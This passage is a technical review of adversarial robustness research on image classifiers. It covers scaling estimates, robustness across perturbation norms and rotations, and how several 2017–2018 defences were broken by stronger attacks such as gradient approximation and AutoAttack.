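Bartoldson and colleagues estimated what larger networks and more images could still achieve. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of seven quality levels. They then fitted the test loss with a formula of this form:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

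N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. A, α and β are constants, while B and E depend on the quality of the images. It was most efficient to increase the network and the data at roughly the same rate when the images were good, but poor images required putting more of the computation into a larger network.

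By following this plan, which earlier work had not followed, the researchers matched the robustness of Wang and colleagues' best network with 20 per cent less training computation. Their own best model reached 73.71 per cent robust accuracy and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the 73.71 per cent model used. That is about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. An extrapolation this long is very uncertain, and it applies to one type of network with one training method. A better method could change the curve, as better image generators already have. Still, the estimate shows that scaling up alone is an impractical way to close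 the gap.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks falls by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a network's size, largely regardless of how it was trained. This figure is an average over random changes, geometric masks, inserted objects and image corruptions. It includes no PGD attack within a fixed budget, so it can't be used to predict robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

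Bartoldson and colleagues also asked people to label the images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that people, too, would score only about 90 per cent on a full set of attacked images. In about 10 per cent of cases the attack had changed the small, blurry picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Adversarial training still teaches a network the original label for such images, and a network that answered as people do would be marked wrong on them.

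## Which image changes does adversarial training leave uncovered?

Most of the robust accuracies given so far were measured against attacks that can change every pixel, but only by a small amount. Adversarial training lowers the loss for the kind of change used in training but gives no direct protection against others, such as a large change to a few pixels or a slight rotation. Researchers began testing PGD-trained networks on such changes within months of the networks' release.

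### How the budgets compare

Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. Training against l2 attacks within that budget therefore never includes such changes. An attacker with the same l2 budget can, however, change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the l-infinity budget of 8/255.

The table shows the most that an attacker can do under three common CIFAR-10 budgets.

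| Budget | Largest change to one value | Greatest l2 length | Greatest l1 sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| l2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| l1, 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

Each budget permits changes that the other two forbid. A network that resisted every change within the l-infinity budget would be guaranteed to resist l2 changes only up to a length of 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual l2 budget. It may resist longer ones, but only testing can show whether it does.

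### Thresholds in the MNIST network

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at budgets other than the one used in training. Accuracy did not suffer at smaller budgets, but on MNIST it dropped sharply just above the training budget of 0.3. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found that the MNIST network classified 88 per cent of the test images correctly at a budget of 0.3 but only half at 0.34.

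The threshold filters in the network's first layer help explain this. They keep black and white pixels distinct under changes of up to 0.3, but an attacker who can turn a black pixel fully white gets the same output as from an originally white pixel. The filters also have a gradient of zero at a black pixel, so an attack that follows gradients cannot detect that a larger change would work.

Schott and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary one that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Rounding alone gave 64 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.3, and accuracy again fell to half at 0.34. They concluded that PGD training achieved little more than rounding. That conclusion is fair for the distance at which the two networks fail, but less so at 0.3, where the PGD-trained network was 24 points more accurate.

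Training at a larger budget did not extend the protection. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained the MNIST network at ten budgets from 0.1 to 1. Accuracy under the training attack was 91.1 per cent at a budget of 0.3. At 0.4, it fell to 11.35 per cent, as did accuracy on clean images. This is exactly the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the network had probably learned to call every image a 1. Sharma and Chen point out that changes of this size are plainly visible. But at a budget of 0.4, a threshold at 0.5 would still separate most black pixels from white ones, so a robust classifier may well exist, and the collapse looks like a failure of the training procedure.

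### Large changes to a few pixels

Sharma and Chen also attacked the original MNIST network without the 0.3 limit. Their elastic-net attack, EAD, searches for an image that minimises

c × (penalty for failing to fool the network) + β × (l1 size) + (l2 size)²

The l1 term favours changes concentrated on a few pixels. The confidence setting requires the wrong class to win by a given margin, which makes the image more likely to fool other networks. The researchers used three undefended networks of the same design to build adversarial versions of 1,000 test images, then tested them on the PGD-trained network. The table gives results for untargeted attacks, with the sizes of the changes averaged over the successful images.

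| Attack | Success (%) | l1 size | l2 size | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 0.8 | 99.9 | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 30 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| EAD, confidence 10 | 39.9 | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, confidence 30 | 94.5 | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| EAD, confidence 50 | 99.6 | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |

Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a total (l1) change of 235. At confidence 30, EAD needed about a seventh of that total, but it changed at least one pixel by almost the full range from black to white. Sharma and Chen argued from example pictures, without testing human observers, that such images look less distorted than PGD images with the same largest change.

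Schott and colleagues tested the network more broadly, with attacks that used its gradients, its scores or only its decisions. They also built a classifier, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), which learns a separate model of the images in each class and picks the class whose model best fits the input. A second version of ABS first rounds each pixel to black or white. The table gives percentage accuracy against the combined attacks for each norm.

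| Network | Clean | l-infinity, 0.3 | l2, 1.5 | l0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| Ordinary with rounding | 98.5 | 64 | 3 | 38 |
| PGD-trained | 98.8 | 88 | 35 | 0 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 8 | 80 | 78 |
| ABS with rounding | 99.0 | 77 | 39 | 82 |

The PGD-trained network was the least robust when the attacker could change a few pixels completely. Changing four pixels fooled it on half the images, compared with nine for the ordinary network. This is consistent with how the threshold filters work, since they block small changes to many pixels but let through a large change to one.

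In the l2 tests, the PGD-trained network kept 88 per cent accuracy under an iterative gradient attack but only 37 per cent under the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified, so it needs no gradient.

No network in the table did well under all three norms. The ABS figures may be too high, because gradients are hard to compute for that model, as Schott and colleagues acknowledge. An early version of ABS for CIFAR-10 reached only 54 per cent accuracy on clean images.

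### Rotations and shifts

A small rotation or shift hardly alters how a picture looks to a person, but it can change many pixel values greatly. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10 per cent of its size in each direction, or three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and five positions along each axis, and counted an image as a failure if any combination fooled the network. The table also gives accuracy for one random rotation and shift.

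| Test set | Training | Clean (%) | Random change (%) | Worst of 775 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
| MNIST | PGD, l-infinity | 98.7 | 88.0 | 1.2 |
| MNIST | Worst of ten rotations and shifts | 99.5 | 99.4 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, l-infinity | 80.2 | 58.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten rotations and shifts | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |
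| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten rotations and shifts | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

PGD training against l-infinity attacks barely helped the CIFAR-10 network withstand rotations and shifts, and it made the MNIST network more vulnerable to shifts. With shifts alone, the PGD-trained MNIST network's accuracy fell to 34.1 per cent, while the ordinary network's fell only to 89.8 per cent. With rotations alone, the two scored about the same. When Engstrom and colleagues combined rotations and shifts with l-infinity changes, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

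The usual training method does not carry over directly, because gradients work poorly for finding the worst rotation. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps on the angle and position left 62.7 per cent accuracy, while ten random tries left 20.1 per cent. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and position vary, whereas the peaks that PGD finds by changing pixel values are of similar height. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts for each image, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. They also classified each test image by a vote among the network's predictions for several random versions of it. With slightly larger rotations and shifts in training, the two methods together raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 82 per cent.

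### What the original claim covered

Before training their networks, Mądry and colleagues specified that they should resist changes bounded in the l-infinity norm, and left broader notions of visual similarity to future research. Their result held up well within those limits. Schott and colleagues measured 88 per cent accuracy under attack on MNIST, close to the 89.3 per cent in the original paper. Attacks that make a few large changes, or that rotate or shift the image, show where the result does not apply but do not refute it.

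The MNIST network was less resistant to long l2 changes than Mądry and colleagues' PGD tests had suggested. Attacks by Schott and colleagues fooled it on half the images with changes of length 1.4, not much more than the 1.1 that was enough for an ordinary network.

### Can one network resist several kinds of change?

Robustness to one kind of image change can conflict with robustness to another, so adding more kinds to the training may not protect against them all. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this conflict for an artificial problem devised by Tsipras and colleagues. That problem has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and 10,000 weak features, each slightly correlated with the label.

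A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists an l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.06, because the attack can reverse only the weak features. An l1 attack with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it can hardly change the sum of the weak features, which averages about 300 for label +1. A classifier that relies on the weak features therefore resists the l1 attack.

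No classifier can resist both the l-infinity and the l1 attack. Suppose the l-infinity attacker reverses the weak features of an input with label +1. The strong feature still usually points to +1, but the weak ones now lean towards −1. The l1 attacker can produce the same pattern by flipping the strong feature of an input with label −1. A classifier cannot tell the two cases apart, so any answer it gives is wrong for one of them. Its average error over the two attacks is at least 50 per cent, no better than always giving the same label. Tramèr and Boneh proved a slightly weaker result for l-infinity changes combined with rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature to a different place among the weak ones. They note that real images are much more complicated than this problem, so the proof does not show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

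To measure the conflict on real images, networks were trained in two ways. The "max" method attacks each training image with every kind of change and trains on the version with the highest loss. The "avg" method trains on all the versions. The "max" networks' error was usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than that of networks trained against each attack separately.

Results were much worse on MNIST, where a network trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks kept only about 50 per cent accuracy. The way it learned to resist l-infinity attacks made its gradients misleading for the l1 and l2 attacks used in training, so it only appeared to resist those. Attacks that don't use gradients revealed this. PGD training can therefore also cause gradient masking, the problem that had undermined one-step training.

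Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, blamed part of the loss on running a separate attack for each norm. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds a single attack that can switch norms along the way:

1. From the current altered image, the program takes one step suited to each norm.
2. It moves each result back within the budget for that norm.
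3. It keeps the result with the highest loss and repeats from there.

An image counts as correctly classified only if l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks all fail on it. By this measure, the method reached 47.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 respectively, while the simpler combinations reached at most 40.6 per cent. On MNIST it reached 58.4 per cent, compared with 42.1 per cent for the best earlier approach. A better training attack recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the MNIST figure is far below the 88 per cent that PGD training achieves against l-infinity attacks alone.

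A network that resists each kind of change separately may still fail when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that use a fraction of the limit on one kind of change and the remaining fraction of the limit on another. They proved that, for a linear classifier, mixing two norms gives no advantage over choosing the better one for each image, and their CIFAR-10 networks behaved similarly. But mixing l-infinity changes with rotations and shifts produced a stronger attack.

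In 2023 Dai and colleagues broadened the comparison with MultiRobustBench, which tests 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. According to Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, average robustness across the attacks had improved, but each model's accuracy under its worst attack was below random guessing. The worst case over 180 combinations is a severe standard, and adding attacks or greater strengths can lower the score but never raise it. Still, the result shows that a model with good average robustness can fail completely against one kind of change. Talluri also describes a 2025 method from Dai and colleagues that keeps training a network as new attacks appear. It helps the network stay resistant to earlier attacks but does not guarantee resistance to kinds of attack left out of the training.

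### How concentrated does an l1 attack need to be?

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether l1 attacks depend on large changes to a few pixels, as the attacks on the MNIST network might suggest. They limited the change to any single value while keeping the l1 budget fixed, and ran three l1 attacks on six ordinary classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations, they looked for the tightest limit that kept at least 95 per cent of the attack's original success.

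A limit of 32/255 or less was enough in every case, and 2/255 was enough in two. At the chosen limits, the median attack kept 97 per cent of its success, although its largest change to any value was about 80 per cent smaller. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, one attack succeeded on 89.0 per cent of images without a limit and on 85.0 per cent with a limit of 4/255, the usual l-infinity budget for ImageNet. Undefended networks therefore have many errors within both kinds of budget.

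One attack succeeded 91.9 per cent of the time when it stayed within the limit throughout its search. When the researchers instead let it finish and then cut its largest changes down to the limit, its success rate fell to 3.8 per cent.

Adversarially trained networks gave more varied results. The table shows results for four CIFAR-10 networks under one of the attacks, a self-adjusting form of PGD, with an l1 budget of 4 and no limit on the change to any single value. Attack success is the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassified after the attack.

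| Network | Trained against | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Nothing | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| PreActResNet-18 | l1 | 87.1 | 8.7 |
| PreActResNet-18, from Maini and colleagues | l-infinity, l2 and l1 | 81.7 | 12.1 |
| XCiT-S12, a transformer | l-infinity | 90.1 | 28.5 |

The transformer was trained only against l-infinity attacks but resisted this l1 attack far better than the ordinary network. Some robustness can therefore carry over from one norm to another, at least at a third of the budget of 12 that Maini and colleagues used. The comparison is only rough because the networks differ in design as well as training.

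For the transformer, even a limit of 64/255, the loosest one tried, reduced the attack's success by more than 5 per cent. One would expect this if l-infinity training had removed many of the errors that small changes can cause and left those that need a large change to a few values. But a second attack kept its success on the same network at 64/255, and on an ImageNet version at 4/255, so the pattern depends partly on the attack. The attacks are also imperfect. A limit could never raise a perfect attack's success, but a limit of 32/255 raised success from 63.5 to 78.8 per cent when Shirian and colleagues attacked one ordinary ImageNet transformer.

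### Agreement with human categories

All of these attacks alter a correctly labelled image. Reznik and colleagues instead generated new images to find out whether robust ImageNet classifiers draw the boundaries between categories where people do. For each image, they chose two of four adversarially trained classifiers and assigned each a different category, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the input to an image generator until each classifier gave its assigned category a high probability. The researchers made 1,008 such images and showed each to ten people, who chose between the two categories.

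People mostly agreed with one another. The majority choice of nine people predicted the tenth person's answer about 86 per cent of the time. Each classifier matched people's answers only 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time on the images made to target it. The four figures had to average close to 50 per cent, because the two classifiers that each image targeted always disagreed about it and a person could agree with only one. A single classifier could still have scored much higher if people had consistently agreed with it, but no classifier did, even on images that all ten people put in the same category.

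A comparison with 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench avoids this constraint, because the researchers had not used them to make the images. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The images were deliberately unusual, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary photographs.

Reznik and colleagues do not think this shows that adversarial training fails at its intended task, because the training constrains a classifier only in small regions around real photographs, and the generated images lie outside those regions. Among the 17 classifiers, they found no significant link between accuracy under PGD attack and agreement with people, so a higher leaderboard rank does not indicate more human-like categories.

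## Which defences of 2017 and 2018 failed outside testing?

Many defences of 2017 and 2018 failed, often within months of publication, against attacks that their designers had claimed they would stop. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, had never claimed that their networks would resist rotations or large changes to a few pixels.

### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and one of them proposed a way to detect adversarial images. They excluded two defences that had proofs. They also excluded ensemble adversarial training, because its designers claimed security only against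 attackers without the weights.

The researchers tested each defence under the perturbation limit and assumptions in its original paper, because a successful attack with larger perturbations would not have refuted the paper's claims. The attacker knew the network and the defence. If the defence made random choices, the attacker knew their probabilities but not their outcomes.

Seven of the nine defences interfered with the gradients that attacks rely on but left the classifier's errors in place. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented six of these completely and one partially. They call the effect "obfuscated gradients", which means gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. In one-step adversarial training, by contrast, the network learns to mislead the attack. They found three kinds:

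- **Shattered gradients.** Part of the defence has no usable gradient. If a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, for instance, most tiny changes have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Numerical errors can also cause this problem.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence makes random choices whenever it classifies an image. A gradient computed for one set of choices may point the wrong way for the next.
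- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence puts the image through a long chain of computations, and the gradient is roughly a product with one factor for each step. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.8 shrinks the gradient to about two ten-billionths of its size, and a factor of 1.2 multiplies it by about 80 million.

None of these effects removes an adversarial example. An attacker who can estimate the gradient in some other way can still find it.

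The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. Budgets are l-infinity unless marked l2, and a dash means that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner quote no comparable original figure.

| Defence | What it does | Test set and budget | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50 | 0 |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet, l2 | Over 60 | 0 |
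| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distances to neighbouring ones | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | – | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units in the network | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | – | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and adds a border | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46 | 9 |
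| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | MNIST, l2 | – | 55 |
| PGD training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on examples from an earlier network as well | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16 | 15 |

Only four of the nine defences had complete public source code, so the researchers wrote their own versions. Their versions of thermometer encoding and the input transformations reproduced the original figures under the original attacks, which shows that faulty copies did not cause the low accuracies.

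Random resizing and padding was easier to attack than its designers thought. The defence enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then adds a randomly placed border to make it 331 pixels wide, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers attacked a small, fixed set of combinations, and the resulting images often failed to fool the network under others. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as "computationally impossible". But an attacker needs only the average gradient across combinations, which a random sample estimates well. Such an attack reduced accuracy to zero, even when it counted as successful only if it worked in all ten trials.

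PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are both based on the idea that adversarial images are improbable, so moving an image towards a more probable one should undo the attack. A rough approximation of the gradient was enough to attack the whole PixelDefend system, although its designers had thought that vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required ruled this out. Combining PixelDefend with PGD training gave no more robustness than PGD training alone.

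Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's own generator could produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged, so its accuracy would be zero. The real version searches imperfectly for the closest generated image, which disrupted the attack. A different attack succeeded 45 per cent of the time on MNIST, the easiest of the test sets. The remaining 55 per cent accuracy therefore came from the flaw in the search.

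### Five warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed results that should make designers suspect their own measurements:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. Many steps should do at least as much damage as one, so the iterative attack is probably stuck.
- An attack without access to the network succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
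- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The list can miss cases of gradient masking. It is still useful because designers can check most of these signs with experiments they would normally run.

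### Thermometer encoding

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. Buckman and colleagues designed thermometer encoding to break this linearity. With ten levels, the encoding compares each pixel value with 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and records a one for every threshold the value exceeds and a zero otherwise. A value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. If an attacker raises it by 8/255 to 0.69, it crosses no threshold and the network receives the same input. The same increase takes a value of 0.59 past 0.6 and turns a zero into a one.

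Ordinary PGD fails against thermometer encoding because the gradient is zero between thresholds. Buckman and colleagues therefore wrote an iterative attack for encoded images. Under that attack, a network with thermometer encoding kept 50 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding adversarial training raised this to 80 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for PGD training alone. The result looked convincing because they had tested the defence with an attack adapted to it.

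Their own experiments showed one of the warning signs. Adversarial images made on an ordinary adversarially trained network cut accuracy to 67 per cent, while the white-box attack left it at 80 per cent.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner treated each threshold as a gradual slope when estimating the gradient, while the network still classified the encoded images as before. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 1 per cent at a budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031, no better than an ordinary network. With adversarial training, it fell from 80 to 30 per cent.

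The encoding made adversarial training less effective because the network trained against the weaker attack for encoded images and did not learn to resist the stronger one. One-step training fails for a similar reason.

### Stochastic activation pruning

The defence by Dhillon and colleagues randomly sets some of each layer's outputs to zero whenever the network classifies an image, and scales up the rest to compensate. The probability of dropping an output depends on its size. An attacker cannot know which outputs will be dropped next time. Dropping more of them made the network seem more robust but slightly lowered its accuracy on unaltered images.

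The designers tested the defence only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Because the defence prunes the network at random, each gradient comes from one version of the network, but the attacker has to fool later versions. If the average gradient for one pixel value is 1 and the pruning adds noise with a standard deviation of 3, a single gradient has the right sign only 63 per cent of the time. The average of ten gradients has the right sign 85 per cent of the time, and an iterative attack benefits from this greater accuracy at every step.

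Averaging ten gradients per step was enough in practice. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also had to correct a numerical fault, because the defence's division by numbers very close to zero produced enormous gradients. Accuracy then fell to 9 per cent at a budget of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031. Accuracy at the larger budget was below 10 per cent even when an image counted as misclassified only if the network got it wrong ten times out of ten.

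The noise had made the attack take about ten times as much computation, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a classifier is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Why two defences kept their figures

PGD training has no rounding step, random choice or long loop that would hide the gradient. Its designers also tested for all five warning signs. Gradient-based attacks fool their CIFAR-10 network on about half of the images, as the original paper reported.

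Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, also kept its figure, but the figure was low. The method has three parts:

1. The program trains a first network and uses iterative attacks on it to make adversarial examples.
2. It adds these examples to the training data of a second network, which otherwise trains on one-step examples to save time.
3. An extra term in the loss keeps the second network's outputs for a clean image and its altered version close together.

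As in ensemble adversarial training, the network being trained cannot weaken examples made on another network, but here those examples come from iterative attacks.

Na and colleagues had tested their network with the strong Carlini-Wagner attack and reported only 16 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.015. At that budget, networks trained with PGD keep more than 70 per cent accuracy. The re-test therefore confirmed that they had measured their defence properly and that it gave little protection.

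PGD training held up in one re-test. That did not prove it robust, but years of public challenges since then have lowered its accuracy under attack by only a few points.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner noted that PGD training had not been shown to work on ImageNet. In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow of Google Brain addressed this in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They trained an Inception v3 network on a mixture of clean and PGD-altered images, which took about six days on 53 graphics cards. The network reached only 3.9 per cent accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 1.5 per cent for the best earlier network.

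They then added a second term to the loss:

adversarial training loss + λ × average of (logits for x − logits for x′)²

Here x is a clean image and x′ is its altered version. Suppose the logits are 5, 1 and 0 for the clean image and 3, 2 and 0 for the altered one. The network predicts the same class for both, but the squared differences sum to 5, so with λ at 0.5 the pair adds 2.5 to the loss. If the clean image shows a cat, ordinary adversarial training teaches the network that both images show a cat. Kannan and colleagues also wanted it to learn that the altered image resembles that particular clean image, and hoped that it would then rely on meaningful features such as the position of the ears.

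With the pairing term, accuracy on attacked ImageNet images rose from 3.9 to 27.9 per cent at a budget of 16/255, while accuracy on clean images was 72 per cent. The gains were much smaller on MNIST (93.2 to 96.4 per cent) and SVHN (44.4 to 46.9 per cent). Kannan and colleagues tried several attacks and reported the lowest accuracy, but the ImageNet attacks took at most ten steps and were all targeted, and targeted attacks are easier to resist than untargeted ones. They acknowledged that nobody had proved the network robust and that later attacks might defeat it.

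Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet model the team had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the team's own test program lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label for 98.6 per cent of the images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1 per cent.

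Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images to learn why short attacks had failed. Around some images, the loss was lower and bumpier than in an undefended network. The bumps meant that an attack needed more steps, but it still made the defended network misclassify the image. By the end of the attacks, both networks had an accuracy close to zero.

They also found that the method departs from the min-max objective in two ways. Its loss includes clean images, so training does not concentrate on the worst allowed change. Its training attack also pushes each image towards a chosen wrong class instead of looking for the change that most increases the loss. The network therefore trains on weaker examples than the min-max objective requires.

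Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence. They said that the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models, which they were investigating. The re-test showed that the released model was not robust, but it did not directly measure the model behind the 27.9 per cent figure. That figure comes from a test with ten attack steps, which is weak evidence of robustness.

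### How logit pairing distorts the loss

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) carried out a broader test in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They pointed out that Engstrom and colleagues had examined a single model trained only on clean images with the pairing term, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining the term with PGD training. They also tested two methods from Kannan and colleagues' paper that need less computation because they train without adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing encourages similar logits for random pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On MNIST, logit squeezing had seemed almost as good as PGD training.

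The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images. The default attack is one PGD run of 40 steps for MNIST and ten for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The strongest attack uses better settings and up to 10,000 random starts for MNIST and 100 for the other two. The perturbation budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for the other two, which is twice the usual value for CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST: default | Strongest | CIFAR-10: default | Strongest | Tiny ImageNet: default | Strongest |
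|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 0.7 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| PGD on half the images | 95.6 | 88.2 | 18.6 | 7.3 | 25.1 | 9.4 |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2 | 89.9 | 21.8 | 10.5 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| PGD on all images | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 | 25.5 | 16.3 |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6 | 85.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 | 25.4 | 16.5 |

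The two methods that need little compute gave almost no real protection. Adversarial logit pairing added between 1.7 and 4.1 points when half the training images were adversarial. When all of them were, it made little difference on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and reduced accuracy on MNIST. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gains were real or came from a distorted loss, but either way they were far smaller than the 24 points claimed for ImageNet. The accuracy of the team's released Tiny ImageNet model fell from 31.8 to 3.6 per cent.

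Plots of the loss around individual images showed many separate peaks for networks trained with the pairing and squeezing methods. For one MNIST network, Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD from 10,000 random starting points around each of several images and recorded the final losses. A loss above 2.3 means that the correct digit has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the other nine digits has a higher probability and the prediction must be wrong. For some images, only a few starting points led to such a loss.

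If one starting point in 1,000 leads to an error, a designer who runs PGD once has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the error and counting the image as safe. The chance that 10,000 runs would all miss it is about 0.005 per cent.

An attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs did not expose the problem either. In a single run it left the MNIST network with logit squeezing at 54.1 per cent accuracy, because the bumps in the loss obstruct this attack as well. Mosbach and colleagues noted on the page for their code, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, that their approach needed a lot of computation, and they asked for attacks that could expose such models with less.

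### Two defences that ignored the informed attacker

*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) tested two defences from a leading computer-vision conference. Both try to clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. One of them, pixel deflection, replaces random pixels with others from nearby and then smooths the result. It changes fewer pixels in the parts of the image that matter most for classification. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) describes the method as effective against the best attacks of the time.

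The other was the high-level representation guided denoiser, the noise-removing network that had won the NIPS 2017 competition. Its designers had noticed that a little noise left in the image can grow from layer to layer until it changes the prediction, so they trained the denoiser to make the classifier's outputs for the cleaned image match those for the original, instead of comparing only the pixels.

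Attacks reduced the accuracy of both pixel deflection and the denoiser to zero with a perturbation budget of 4/255, smaller than in either original paper. Targeted attacks succeeded 97 per cent of the time against pixel deflection and 100 per cent against the denoiser.

Pixel deflection, like the ICLR defences, makes random choices and lacks usable gradients, but the denoiser is an ordinary network with a usable gradient and no randomness. Standard PGD defeated it without modification when applied to the denoiser and classifier together. The original white-box tests had assumed an attacker who knew the classifier but was unaware of the denoiser. Carlini and Wagner had earlier called such attackers "oblivious" and included them only as an extremely weak test. The denoiser's competition win is still evidence of how it performs against attackers without access to the system, which is what most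 of that contest measured.

### AutoAttack in 2020

These re-tests all required experts to study each defence or search for good attack settings. AutoAttack reduced this work by applying the same four attacks to every classifier. Only one of the 49 classifiers without random components kept its published robust accuracy, and its designers had tested it unusually thoroughly, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

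The errors were large enough to change the ranking of defences. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers at a budget of 8/255. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, from 2017, scored 44.04 per cent, down from a published 47.04. Seven of the other classifiers had higher published scores than that network but scored lower than it under AutoAttack. The highest published score, 68.7 per cent, fell to 36.45.

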